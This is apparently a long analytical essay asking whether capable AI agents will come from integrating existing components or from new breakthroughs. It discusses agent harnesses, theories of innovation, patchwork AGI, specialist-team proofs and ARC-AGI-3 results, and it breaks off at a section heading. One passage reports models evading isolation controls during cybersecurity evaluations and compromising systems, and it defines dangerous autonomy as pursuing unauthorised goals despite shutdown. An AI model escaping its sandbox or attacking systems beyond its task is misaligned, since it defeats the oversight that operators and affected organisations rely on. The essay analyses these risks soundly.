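# Do Capable AI Agents Come from Integrating Existing Components or from New Breakthroughs?

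## What counts as integration and what counts as a breakthrough

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings, choosing an action and reacting to the result. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, which ordinary software connects to files, web browsers and other programs. Such agents already write software and carry out long computer tasks. Forecasters disagree about what would turn them into agents that can work alone, for long periods, in almost any field. Some think engineers only have to connect parts that already exist, while others think an idea is still missing. A third group expects one learning system with enough data and computing power to learn what people used to build by hand, so that neither clever connections nor a new idea would matter much.

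The answer matters most for agents that could do serious harm. If all the parts of a dangerous autonomous agent already exist, many people could soon assemble one, since many of the parts are on sale or free to download. If an idea is missing, when such an agent arrives depends on a discovery that nobody can schedule. On the training view, the timing depends mostly on the few organisations that can pay for the largest computers. To weigh these views, we need to know what "parts", "connecting" and "idea" mean, and these words are hard to define.

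### Agent, model and harness

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, separates what an agent does from how engineers build one. An agent perceives, tracks the state of its task, decides, acts and adapts to feedback. Any system that keeps this loop going qualifies, whether it runs on hand-written rules or a neural network. A program that answers once and stops does not qualify, and neither does a script that repeats the same steps whatever happens.

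An agent built on a language model consists of a model and a harness. The model is the trained neural network. The harness is the software around it that gives it tools, memory, context, a control loop and checks. Many engineers call this software a scaffold. Some authors use that word only for what engineers assemble before a run starts, but Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, point out that the harness keeps rebuilding those contents during the run, so the two can't be cleanly separated. They also stress that a language model without a harness is not an agent, because it has no lasting loop of its own.

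Guo and colleagues write an agent as A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model (or several models) and H is the harness, which they divide into six parts. For example, suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix an online shop that charges the wrong total when a customer enters two discount codes. The *observation interface* turns the state of the project, such as a list of files and an error log, into text that the model can process. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the *context manager* selects the bug report, the instructions, the file that calculates prices, and descriptions of the available tools. The *control loop* then calls the model, which might propose running the tests for the pricing code.

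The *action interface* converts the model's proposal into a real command and runs it. The observation interface then returns the output, which shows that one test fails because a total is too low. On the next turn of the loop, the model proposes an edit to one line. The *state and artifact store* keeps the plan, the edit and a record of earlier attempts, so at step forty the agent has a chance to avoid a mistake it made at step three. The *verification and governance layer* reruns the tests, undoes the edit if it broke something else, blocks commands that reach outside the project folder, and requires a person's approval before the fix goes live. If a test still fails, the loop repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

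The division into six parts is for convenience, and the argument does not depend on it. Gertler and colleagues count eight, partly because they separate the sandbox (the technical boundary around the agent) from permissions (what the agent may do inside that boundary without asking). The two differ because an agent can delete the wrong files without leaving the sandbox. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, arrives at four conditions by removing one at a time and looking at what remains. Without the loop, the system answers only once. Without tools, it cannot act on the project. Without context management, its accumulated history overwhelms it on any task with many steps. Without at least one check that does not depend on the model following instructions, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reported.

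The boundary between model and harness also moves as models learn functions that hand-built components once provided, a process called absorption. For example, developers now train models in interactive environments to plan, call tools, check their work and recover from errors. Guo and colleagues expect absorption to change the division of labour without eliminating the harness, which still has to provide safety controls, stored state and access to the environment.

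### A test with two halves

Integration means gaining a new ability by connecting existing components, without inventing a new component or learning method. A breakthrough is a new method or principle that makes possible, or far easier, what more effort on the old methods did not achieve. General training means improving one learning system's abilities with more data, computing power and practice, instead of designing its parts by hand.

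To tell integration from a better component, researchers can hold the components fixed and change the connections between them. If the new ability appears, the connections produced it. The reverse test keeps the connections and swaps in a new component. Researchers can run both tests on language-model agents, because they can put the same model into different harnesses and different models into the same harness. For example, on SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of programming tasks, the model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another.

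Three problems complicate this test. Gertler and colleagues caution that the comparison did not equalise computing effort, so a harness might win because it lets the model do more work. Developers also fine-tune models together with particular harnesses, which gives a model an advantage in the harness it was trained with. Finally, an ability may need both changes at once. If only the new model in the new harness succeeds, it makes no sense to ask which change was responsible. A careful experimenter would therefore test all four combinations of old and new models and harnesses.

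Even then, the test only distinguishes the effect of the connections from the effect of the components. A better component may come from a new learning method, which would be a breakthrough, or from the old method with ten times the computing power, which would be general training. To tell those two apart, researchers must run another experiment that keeps the learning method fixed and varies only the scale.

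### New parts and new arrangements

Researchers studying industrial innovation met the same problem decades ago. They usually classified an innovation as either incremental or radical. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) found this incomplete, because some products that used almost no new technology had ruined the leading firms in their industries. They proposed asking separately whether an innovation overturns the core concepts behind the components and whether it changes how the components are linked. They illustrate this mainly with the example of a company that makes large ceiling fans.

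| | Links stay the same | Links change |
|---|---|---|
| **Core concepts stay** | Incremental: a better blade or a stronger motor | Architectural: a portable fan with much the same blade, motor and controls |
| **Core concepts change** | Modular: a digital dialling device replaces an analogue one in a telephone | Radical: central air conditioning |

Integration, in the sense defined above, belongs in the top right cell. Henderson and Clark found evidence that this kind of innovation can be hard even when the parts already exist. They studied the makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that position a patterned mask over a silicon wafer so that light can print a circuit on it. Four times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the industry rearranged the machine while leaving its core technologies largely unchanged, and each time a new entrant took the lead.

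Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners, in which the mask touches the wafer. In 1973 it introduced a machine that could also hold the mask slightly above the wafer to avoid damage, but customers rarely used that mode. The mechanism that sets the gap has to be much more accurate in that mode than in contact mode, and its accuracy depends on how it fits with the parts around it. Kasper had only slightly modified its old mechanism, and when customers complained, it mostly blamed errors in the customers' own processing. Its engineers then examined a rival machine from Canon, which had solved the problem, and concluded that it was a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

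Perkin-Elmer, a later leader, made a mistake more relevant to forecasting. Its engineers correctly predicted how the individual components of two competing designs would improve, but they did not foresee how better lenses and better light-sensitive coatings would work together. That interaction determined which design won.

This evidence comes from one industry, which Henderson and Clark chose partly because it offered several examples of what they were looking for. Kasper had other troubles too, including rapid changes of management. Canon's machine also needed some new knowledge about a component, namely how to build a steadier gap mechanism, so even the main example falls between two cells of the table. Henderson and Clark accept this and call the distinctions "matters of degree". Still, the cases show that when only rearrangement remains, that step can be difficult and unpredictable,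 and experts can fail to recognise it even when they are looking at it.

### Is every invention a recombination?

A more serious objection to the distinction, held by some economists, is that new things are nearly always combinations of old ones. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) modeled economic growth with new ideas coming from reconfigured old ones, much as a plant-breeding station crosses existing varieties. Possible combinations are abundant in this model, and the capacity to process them into usable form is the ultimate limit on growth.

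The economist W. Brian Arthur, in *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, goes further, arguing that novel technologies always come from existing ones. Satellite navigation, for example, combines satellites, atomic clocks, radio receivers and computer chips. Arthur applies the claim even to penicillin, which began with a mould that happened to kill bacteria, because making a usable drug required existing biochemical methods to isolate, purify and produce the active substance. His argument works, but if methods of manufacture count as parent technologies, it is hard to imagine anything that would not count as a recombination. Arthur concedes that which parents are important is partly a matter of taste.

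In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) studied US patents from 1790 to 2010 using the codes the patent office assigns to whatever makes an invention new. They found that 77% of the patents carry at least two codes. About 60% introduced a new combination of codes and about 40% reused an old one, a ratio that stayed steady for two centuries, while new codes became much rarer after about 1870. Youn and colleagues conclude that combination of existing technologies drives invention almost entirely. However, the office reclassifies old patents whenever it adds a code, so a capability that examiners recognised late can appear in the data as an old one. The real slowdown in new capabilities may therefore be milder than the count of new codes suggests.

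Recombination also depends on building simpler combinations first. *Where Darwin doesn't fit* describes a simulation by Arthur and his colleague Wolfgang Polak in which a computer wired simple logic circuits together at random. Whenever a circuit met a need on a list, it became a building block for later attempts. After about a quarter of a million steps, the program had produced an eight-bit adder, the basis of a simple calculator. When Arthur and Polak removed the simpler needs from the list, the complex circuits never appeared, because the program had the same elementary parts but lacked the intermediate circuits. An advanced agent can therefore be out of reach even when all its elementary parts exist.

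In *The structure of invention* (2007), Arthur does offer a way to keep a separate category for radical novelty. A technology belongs in it if it achieves its purpose by a new base principle, meaning a new idea of how to use some effect. The turbojet qualifies because it pushes an aircraft with a jet of gas, whereas earlier engines turned a propeller. James Watt's steam engine had enormous economic importance but does not qualify, because it added a separate condenser to an engine that worked on the same principle as before. Arthur admits that there are grey areas, and one of the most important inventions in recent AI falls into them.

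### The transformer, classified twice

The transformer is the neural-network design behind most large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for translation. Its central mechanism, attention, lets the network weigh all the other positions in a text as it processes each one.

The case for calling the transformer a recombination is strong. The best translation systems of the time already used attention alongside recurrence, in which the network processes text one word at a time. Residual connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer) and layer normalisation (which keeps signals in a steady range) also came from earlier work that *Attention Is All You Need* cites. Vaswani and colleagues removed recurrence and arranged the remaining components into a new architecture.

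The case for calling the transformer a breakthrough is just as strong. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a tutorial, explains that a recurrent network needs its internal state at each word to compute its state at the next, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the text. Extra processors cannot shorten that sequence of steps. A transformer handles all positions at the same time, but it compares every pair of them, so the work grows with the square of the length. Training became much faster, and translations also improved. This closely fits the definition of a breakthrough, because more effort on the old method could not have removed the need to process words in order.

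Neither Henderson and Clark's table nor Arthur's criterion settles whether the Transformer was integration or a breakthrough. The Transformer kept most of the earlier systems' components, which suggests an architectural innovation, but discarded their core concept, which suggests a radical one. Using attention alone was a new principle for translating text, but earlier systems already used attention to help with translation. The hold-one-fixed test doesn't settle it either, because Vaswani and colleagues removed a component and rewired the others at the same time.

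What counts as integration at one level is a new component at the level above because, as Arthur stresses, every component of a technology is itself a technology with components of its own. The transformer is a new arrangement of parts inside a neural network, but an engineer who builds an agent uses it as a single new part. Two forecasters can therefore argue for years over whether an advance is integration or a breakthrough while expecting exactly the same events.

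### The question that survives

It is more useful to ask how predictable, expensive and sudden the remaining step from today's agents to far more capable ones will be than to label it integration or a breakthrough. Past inventions have differed widely in all three respects, even when their principles were already well known.

The cost of turning a known principle into a working device varies widely. By the late 1930s many physicists understood that a nuclear chain reaction could release enormous energy. Most of the work on the atomic bomb went into subproblems, above all separating two nearly identical forms of uranium. One pass through a gas-diffusion unit could enrich the material by a factor of 1.0043 at best, so the method needed thousands of units in a row, and the uranium gas corroded the seals until engineers made new ones from Teflon. Only a state could pay for that. The Wright brothers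 did the same kind of work on the scale of a workshop. The principles of powered flight were familiar by 1900, and the brothers solved four subproblems: control, wing shape, a light engine and an efficient propeller.

Breakthroughs also vary in how suddenly they arrive. Lee de Forest added a third electrode to a vacuum tube in the early 1900s to amplify radio signals, but it did not work. In 1911 and 1912, several engineers, including de Forest, built working amplifiers almost simultaneously by wiring the same tube to standard circuit parts. A slightly different circuit produced pure radio waves and led to modern transmitters. Penicillin took 13 years to get from Alexander Fleming's observation to a usable drug.

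The three answers need not go together. Perkin-Elmer's engineers had good forecasts of every part but still failed to predict the outcome. The last step could be expensive even if only integration remains, and a missing idea could still come soon or be found by more than one laboratory.

Judging whether a step is sudden requires a measure of ability. The most widely used measure for agents is the time horizon, the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. An agent with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

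The ability that worries people most is dangerous autonomy, the ability to pursue harmful or unauthorised goals over long periods without human help, despite ordinary obstacles such as a locked account, a failed command or a machine being switched off. One incident has already come close in some respects. OpenAI reported that during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 its models got past isolation controls and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and other organisations' systems. Breaking in does not by itself show that an agent could keep running for months with nobody paying for its computers. Like the time horizon, dangerous autonomy is a property of a model and a harness together. Gertler and colleagues note that in preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold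 under the harness and instructions of its commercial products.

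## The case that existing components are enough

Long before language models existed, people argued that intelligence is mostly a matter of joining parts. Allen Newell (1973), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, complained that experimental psychologists were very good at studying single mental functions but never put them together. Newell, one of the founders of AI research, was commenting on the papers at a symposium. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had found, such as people's tendency to remember the end of a list best, and 24 either-or questions that drove their experiments, such as whether memory is one store or two. He admired the work, but he could not see how another thirty years of it would explain how a person thinks.

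Newell argued that psychologists lacked the *control structure*, which he also called the glue. He compared the mind to the programming language Fortran, which has operations such as addition and the sine function but also needs rules that determine which operation comes next, depending on the data. Psychologists had models of memory and perception without such rules, so they made up a new sequence of steps for each experiment, and their disputes never ended.

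Newell suggested building models complete enough to perform the experimental task, or studying all of one complicated activity, such as chess. His most ambitious suggestion was a single program that could do many tasks, such as everything in a standard intelligence test. He worked on such a system, Soar, until his death in 1992 (Mind Hacks, 2015).

People who apply this argument to AI tend to leave out that Newell was writing about psychology, and that he thought AI, his other field, was accumulating results well enough. They also tend to leave out that psychologists lacked the control structure needed to connect the parts. If nobody knows how to build one, building it takes a breakthrough, even when every other part already exists. The case for integration therefore depends on ordinary engineering being enough to build the control structure.

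Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, thought the glue could itself consist of small parts. In his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, a child builds a tower of blocks using a process called Builder. Builder only switches on other processes that find a block, grasp it and put it in place, and these rely on simpler ones in turn. None of them could build a tower alone. Minsky concluded that a mind gets its power from the variety of its parts, and that researchers are wrong to look for one master principle. The book sketches how such a society might work, but the sketch is far from a working program.

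### General ability as a set of services

K. Eric Drexler, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired, turned the idea into a forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that nobody would need to build one mind that does everything, because very advanced AI could arrive as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a machine part.

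Drexler's main evidence is that organisations already have abilities no single person has. A chemical company needs people who know organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations. They can learn these subjects separately because the subjects have little in common, and merging their daily work would bring little benefit. The manager who coordinates them needs only a small part of what each one knows. He expected the same economics to hold for machines. A single opaque system that did all these jobs would have to reproduce the division of labour inside itself, where nobody could inspect it.

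Such a collection needs a way to match tasks to services. Drexler pictured every possible task as a point in a space where similar tasks lie close together, and each service as a tile that covers a region of that space. Engineers already know how to do this kind of matching. They train a network to turn requests and services into lists of numbers that are close together when the two match well, then search for the service whose list is closest to the request's. Drexler noted that Alibaba recommended products this way among billions of items and customers. When a task falls into a gap between tiles, another service develops a new component for it.

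Drexler's argument depends mostly on this last service. In his 2019 slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he writes, "Automated service development is general intelligence". So his model assumes that making new components will itself break down into tasks that machines can do, rather than that the components of 2019 were enough. He expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

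Language models have since weakened part of the argument. Drexler thought it would be surprising if any single network design were best for choosing Go moves, recognising faces and translating English into French. A single large language model can now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. In 2023 he conceded that this significantly undercuts his claim that a single general system would be needlessly complicated. He did not think it decisive, because companies still adapt general models to narrow jobs.

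### How parts might strengthen one another

If one model can supply so many abilities, the integrator's job is to surround it with what it lacks rather than to collect specialists. Seth Herd, who had spent about twenty years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, made this case in 2023, just after programs such as AutoGPT began running a language model in a loop and letting it set its own subgoals. Herd compared a language model on its own to a person with excellent automatic language skills and little else. The user has to supply the goal, judge the answer and decide what to try next. A harness can take over these jobs, which psychologists call executive function. It can also add access to tools and a searchable record of past events, known as episodic memory.

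Herd's central claim was that these additions reinforce one another. Suppose an agent fails to order a hairbrush online. A checking step first identifies which part of the task went wrong. If the agent found a hairbrush but could not complete the order, it searches its memory for purchases from similar websites. If it never found one, it looks for cases where a shop listed the same product under another name. The check makes the memory search more precise, and the search results help the planner make a better plan. If the plan succeeds, the agent stores it in memory. Because improving one part makes the others more useful, Herd expected progress to compound. He also expected many contributors, because writing a harness costs very little compared with training a model.

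Herd acknowledged that AutoGPT often got stuck in loops or lost track of its goal, and that repeated calls to a large model were slow and expensive. He also thought that larger models might replace the approach. To some extent they have, since developers now train models to plan and check their own work.

Ben Goertzel's *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2018) had already called this kind of mutual help *cognitive synergy*. In his account, a general intelligence has different processes for different kinds of memory, such as facts, skills and past episodes. Each process tends to get stuck when it has too many possibilities to consider, and the others help it past the bottleneck. For example, a reasoning process might face a million possible next inferences, and a memory of similar problems could cut them to ten.

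Goertzel expressed this as an inequality between costs. Put simply, two processes have synergy when the detour is cheaper than pressing on:

cost of handing the problem over + cost of the other process's work + cost of handing the result back < cost of continuing alone

The inequality also implies that connecting two components gains nothing if they represent the world so differently that translating between them takes too much computation. Goertzel hoped his formal model would eventually let people evaluate how much synergy a given design allows.

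A recent version of the argument, *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2026), returns to Newell's glue. Chang regards language models as huge stores of patterns. In his view, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any task people routinely do, also needs a layer above the model that recruits the right patterns, checks how the model uses them, remembers earlier commitments and decides when to stop. In one experiment, he showed models two examples in which a minus sign meant addition (7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7), and every leading model he tested then answered 11 to 8 − 3. A little context can evidently redirect a very large model. But these models could already add, so the experiment is no evidence that coordination can supply an ability a model lacks.

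### A patchwork of agents

Companies might also connect the parts without anyone intending to build a general intelligence. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls the possible result a *patchwork AGI*, where general ability first appears in a group of agents that individually lack it.

In one example, a group of agents can produce a financial analysis that no member could produce alone. Agent A coordinates the work and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to find trends in those figures. Agent A then combines the results into a summary.

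The economic argument resembles Drexler's. The most powerful model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper agents that are good enough, and a market of specialized agents develops over time. These agents stay isolated unless they can find one another and exchange work, so Tomašev and colleagues give communication standards a central role. The Model Context Protocol connects models to outside tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets separately built agents pass tasks to one another. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of such standards may matter as much as better agent skills. The network stays sparse while connecting agents is expensive, but it could grow very quickly if that cost falls close to zero. Such growth would not establish how suddenly general ability would follow.

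The financial report is weaker evidence than it looks, because one agent with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code could write the same report. Agents B, C and D differ mainly in their tools, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that the agents in a group may be copies of one model. They also propose a stricter criterion, that a group routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide range of fields. A fair test would compare the group with a single agent that has all the group's tools and the same computing budget.

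One of their reasons for expecting a patchwork may not last. When they wrote, most models had time horizons below three hours on software tasks, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has found that time horizons grow exponentially. As single agents manage longer tasks, task length becomes a weaker reason for needing a group of agents, though this doesn't affect the argument from cost.

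Some critics would deny that a patchwork of components is intelligent at all. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell hold that intelligence means solving many problems with a few ideas, which they contrast with "vast assemblages of diverse calculators". In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies that human experts look much more like the calculators. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. In 1998 Garry Kasparov only drew 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier, because this time both players had computers to calculate tactics. Kilov argues that if such narrow expertise counts as intelligence in people, an "archipelago of experts" made of millions of specialised modules should count too.

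This answers a question about definitions well, but it matters less for forecasting. Every expert in Kilov's examples learned a narrow skill and could have learned a different one, which a fixed set of modules cannot do. To keep up with people, a system of modules needs a way to add new ones, and Drexler proposed automated development for this purpose.

### A proof that specialists win

In *Position*, a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) go further and try to prove that a team of specialists must learn far more efficiently than one large model.

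They represent each input as D numbers, or a point in D-dimensional space. The inputs for each of K real tasks lie on a surface with at most d dimensions, where d is far smaller than D, just as a mountain's surface has two dimensions although the mountain stands in three. A single model covering the whole space with N training examples has an error of roughly N^(−1/D). Specialists that each cover one surface, with a router that sends every input to the right one, have a total error of roughly K × N^(−1/d). To reduce the error to ε, the single model needs about ε^(−D) examples and the specialists need about K^d × ε^(−d).

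The difference is enormous even with small numbers. If D is 10, d is 2, there are five tasks and the target error is 0.1, the single model needs 10^10 examples, or ten billion. The specialists need 5² × 10², or 2,500.

However, this gap comes from an assumption about the single model. All the data lie on two-dimensional surfaces, whichever model is learning from them, but Liao and colleagues assume that the single model must deal with all ten dimensions because it has no information about the structure. A learner can benefit from structure without being told about it. For example, the simple nearest-neighbour method finds the stored example most similar to a new question and copies its answer. New questions lie on the same surfaces as the stored examples, so the distance to the nearest example shrinks at the two-dimensional rate as examples are added, however large D is. About 100 examples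 on each of the five surfaces, or 500 in total, are enough. The specialists' figure of 2,500 is higher because Liao and colleagues add up the errors on the five tasks instead of averaging them. With errors averaged for both, each approach needs about 500 examples, so the specialists have no exponential advantage.

Specialists might still do better where two surfaces pass close to each other, because the nearest example could then belong to the wrong task. But they help there only if the router can tell such inputs apart, and the main result assumes that the router's mistakes are negligible. Liao and colleagues later estimate those mistakes with a formula that does not include D. The router receives the same ten-dimensional inputs as the single model but avoids the penalty because the formula treats it as a network with a fixed number of parameters, and the single model would also avoid the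 penalty if it were treated this way.

Liao and colleagues also describe an "Average Trap", in which one set of parameters must compromise between tasks whose ideal parameters differ. This can happen in a small network. In their comparison of sample sizes, however, they assume a network large enough to fit all its training data, and such a network can respond differently to different inputs. If a router can recognise which task an input belongs to, so can the early layers of a single model. Some single models, called mixture-of-experts models, even contain a learned router that sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. Liao and colleagues accept that this design uses the same principle as their simplest team of agents.

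They also accept that groups of agents often fail in practice, which they blame on poor design. Their theorem guarantees an advantage only when the connections between agents are well designed, so a group's failure is never evidence against it. The derivation gives a reason to expect that specialisation sometimes helps, but the size of the benefit has to be measured by experiment.

### What a checker is worth

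A better argument for integration uses simpler mathematics. If every step of a task must succeed and the steps fail independently, the chance of finishing the task is the product of the steps' chances of success. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of completing a twenty-step task.

Now add a component that checks each step and allows one retry. Let p be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, c the share of errors that the checker catches, and r the chance that a retry succeeds. The reliability of a step becomes

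p + (1 − p) × c × r

If the checker catches 80% of errors and a retry is as reliable as a first attempt, the success rate for each step rises from 95% to 98.8% (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95). The whole task now succeeds 79% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but in this example adding an existing component helps as much as switching to a new model that makes about a quarter as many mistakes.

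| Arrangement | One step | Twenty steps | Number of steps at which half of tasks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 95% | 36% | about 14 |
| Checker catches 80% of errors | 98.8% | 79% | about 57 |
| Checker catches 80%, but only half of retries succeed | 97% | 54% | about 23 |
| Checker catches 20% of errors | 96% | 44% | about 17 |

The last row shows what happens when the checker shares the model's blind spots. If the model in the agent that repairs an online shop's discount codes misunderstands how two discounts should combine, it writes the wrong formula, and a second copy of the same model may well approve it for the same reason. A test that the shop's own programmers wrote is more likely to expose the mistake. Engineers therefore cannot assume that they get an 80% checker by calling the model again.

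Retries have a similar problem. A model that slipped by chance will probably succeed the second time, but one that lacks the skill the step requires will usually fail again. The third row of the table therefore assumes that only half of the retries succeed, and most of the gain from the checker disappears.

The calculation also assumes that the checker never raises a false alarm. If it wrongly rejected 10% of good steps and the agent redid them, the 79% would fall to about 71%. The calculation also treats every error the checker misses as fatal, which is too pessimistic, since agents sometimes notice a mistake several steps later and repair it. Even with the good checker, errors still accumulate over longer tasks, and 98.8% reliability per step leaves a 30% chance of success over a hundred steps.

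### Synergy and weak parts

The main objection to the integration view is that its supporters assert synergy more often than they measure it. Herd and Goertzel described ways in which components could help one another, and Tomašev and colleagues described a scenario, but these descriptions don't show how large the effect is. Researchers could measure it by running the same agent on the same tasks with neither memory nor a checker, with each alone, and with both. There would be synergy if the gain from adding both were larger than the sum of the two separate gains.

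Even this experiment can mislead. Suppose that two components each halve the error rate of every step and do not affect each other. An agent that is 80% reliable per step completes a twenty-step task about 1% of the time. Either component alone raises this to 12%, and both together raise it to 36%. The joint gain of 35 points is much more than the 22 points from adding the separate gains, so the components seem to have synergy. If the agent is instead 95% reliable per step, either component raises success from 36% to 60%, and both raise it to 78%. The joint gain of 42 points is now less than the sum of the separate gains, 48 points, so the components seem partly redundant. Both impressions arise because the success rates of the steps multiply. Researchers who want to show real synergy therefore have to measure how the components affect each other within the task, for instance whether the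 memory returns the right episode more often when a checker supplies the search terms.

Components can also interfere with each other. A memory that returns irrelevant episodes fills the limited text a model can take in, and an overly cautious checker makes an agent redo work that was already right. Adding components creates more of these interactions to get right, and experts can misjudge them badly, as the makers of lithography machines did.

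Another objection is that a connected system can be no more reliable than its weakest component. If a task has nineteen steps that each succeed 99.9% of the time and one that succeeds half the time, the agent completes it 49% of the time. Perfecting the nineteen reliable steps would raise that to only 50%, so almost all of the remaining improvement has to come from the component that handles the unreliable step.

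Supporters of integration can reply that a well-connected system works around its weak parts by passing a difficult step to a better specialist or to a person. Tomašev and colleagues expect that a patchwork might hire people for narrow expert jobs or physical work while it keeps control of the goals. This is a reasonable answer as long as some available component or person can do the step. Otherwise, better connections cannot raise the product much above zero.

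## The case that a new idea is still missing

Several prominent researchers think that today's language models all lack an important ability, which neither switching to another of them nor building a better harness would supply. They disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun thinks it is an understanding of the physical world, François Chollet has emphasised picking up new skills quickly, and Steven Byrnes thinks the learning algorithm is the wrong kind. Each claim needs its own test, because a result that refutes one may not refute the others.

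### A model of the physical world

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, described his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Its central component is a *world model*, a network that predicts how a situation will change if the agent takes a given action. To plan, the agent tries many sequences of actions inside the world model, scores the predicted outcomes and carries out the best sequence. An agent clearing a table could then predict, without trying it, that one more push would send a glass over the edge.

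LeCun wants this component to learn from continuous sensory data such as video. It should predict a summary of what happens next rather than every pixel, because nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move, and those details rarely matter for a plan.

LeCun also compares how much data children and language models take in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry around two megabytes per second. That comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. He concludes that text is too narrow a source to produce human-level intelligence. The comparison is rough, because bytes are a poor measure of information and most of what a child sees at one moment repeats what it saw the moment before.

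LeCun has also argued that a model that writes one word at a time must eventually go wrong, because each word adds a small risk of a fatal mistake. As with the twenty-step task, the remedy is to catch mistakes and let the model repair them.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January that the idea that transformers are a dead end is "clearly wrong" (Stellar Moments, *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age*, 2026). In a Stanford interview that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said that the success of transformers with language was probably his only scientific surprise in 15 years. He had not expected a system to learn so much from the internet without acting in the world. He suspects that language contains more information about the world than linguists thought, and that human testers pass on some of their own experience when they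 rate a model's answers.

LeCun's claim would be seriously weakened if an agent that had learned mainly from text could pick up unfamiliar physical tasks about as fast as people do, as when a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours. There is no public record of an agent doing this. The place to look for one is work on robots and self-driving cars. Results in a series of video games have already contradicted a stronger claim, that language models cannot build a world model of any kind and plan with it.

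### Learning a new game

Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. If two people play chess equally well but one needed ten times as much practice, that person is less intelligent in this sense. A model trained on millions of examples could therefore be very skilled without being very intelligent.

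Chollet designed a series of puzzles, the ARC benchmarks, to measure this. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The third version of the benchmark, which appeared in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, learn the rules and plan how to reach the goal. People can solve all of the games.

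At first, language models could solve almost none of the ARC-AGI-3 games. In *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, ddxgz reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. These scores looked like good evidence for a missing idea, but within months a system called Tycho scored 100% on the public demonstration games for $2,986, according to a July 29 entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Tycho can have a builder write a program that simulates the game, test that program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Developers can study the public games in advance, so this result is weaker than it sounds.

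OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then played games outside the public set, and its score depended heavily on the harness. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Its score rose to 98.6% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for keeping the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compressing long conversations. At a low reasoning setting, the same change raised the score from 17.5% to 98.0%. The best run reached 99.9%.

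Most of what Astra still lacked was a way to retain its own reasoning, and existing software supplied it. This supports the integration view. But the jump from below 1% came with a new model, and a benchmark score cannot show whether OpenAI achieved this through a new learning method or more of the same kind of training.

Astra was also efficient. ARC Prize had tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels. On average it used about half as many. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra's result is close to the observation that should count against Chollet's argument, and it came within a year.

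A narrower version of the argument still holds. ARC Prize counted the actions a player takes inside a game, but Chollet's definition also includes what the player brings to it. A language model has trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. People have years of experience and a brain shaped by evolution, and nobody knows how to measure these two kinds of preparation in the same units. Astra has matched people at learning a small new game, but its training is still far less efficient than the way a child learns.

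The 99.9% run was also expensive, at about $19,000. Spread over all 135 games in the benchmark, that would be $139 per game, but the run covered only some of them, so the actual cost per game was higher. Human players received about $13 per attempt and $5 for each game they completed.

ARC Prize does not consider Astra to be AGI because the games have fixed rules and clear goals. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it is now considering tests of open-ended innovation. Such tests are a sensible next step, but if every solved benchmark leads to a harder one, it is hard to say which result would show that no idea is missing.

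### A different learning algorithm

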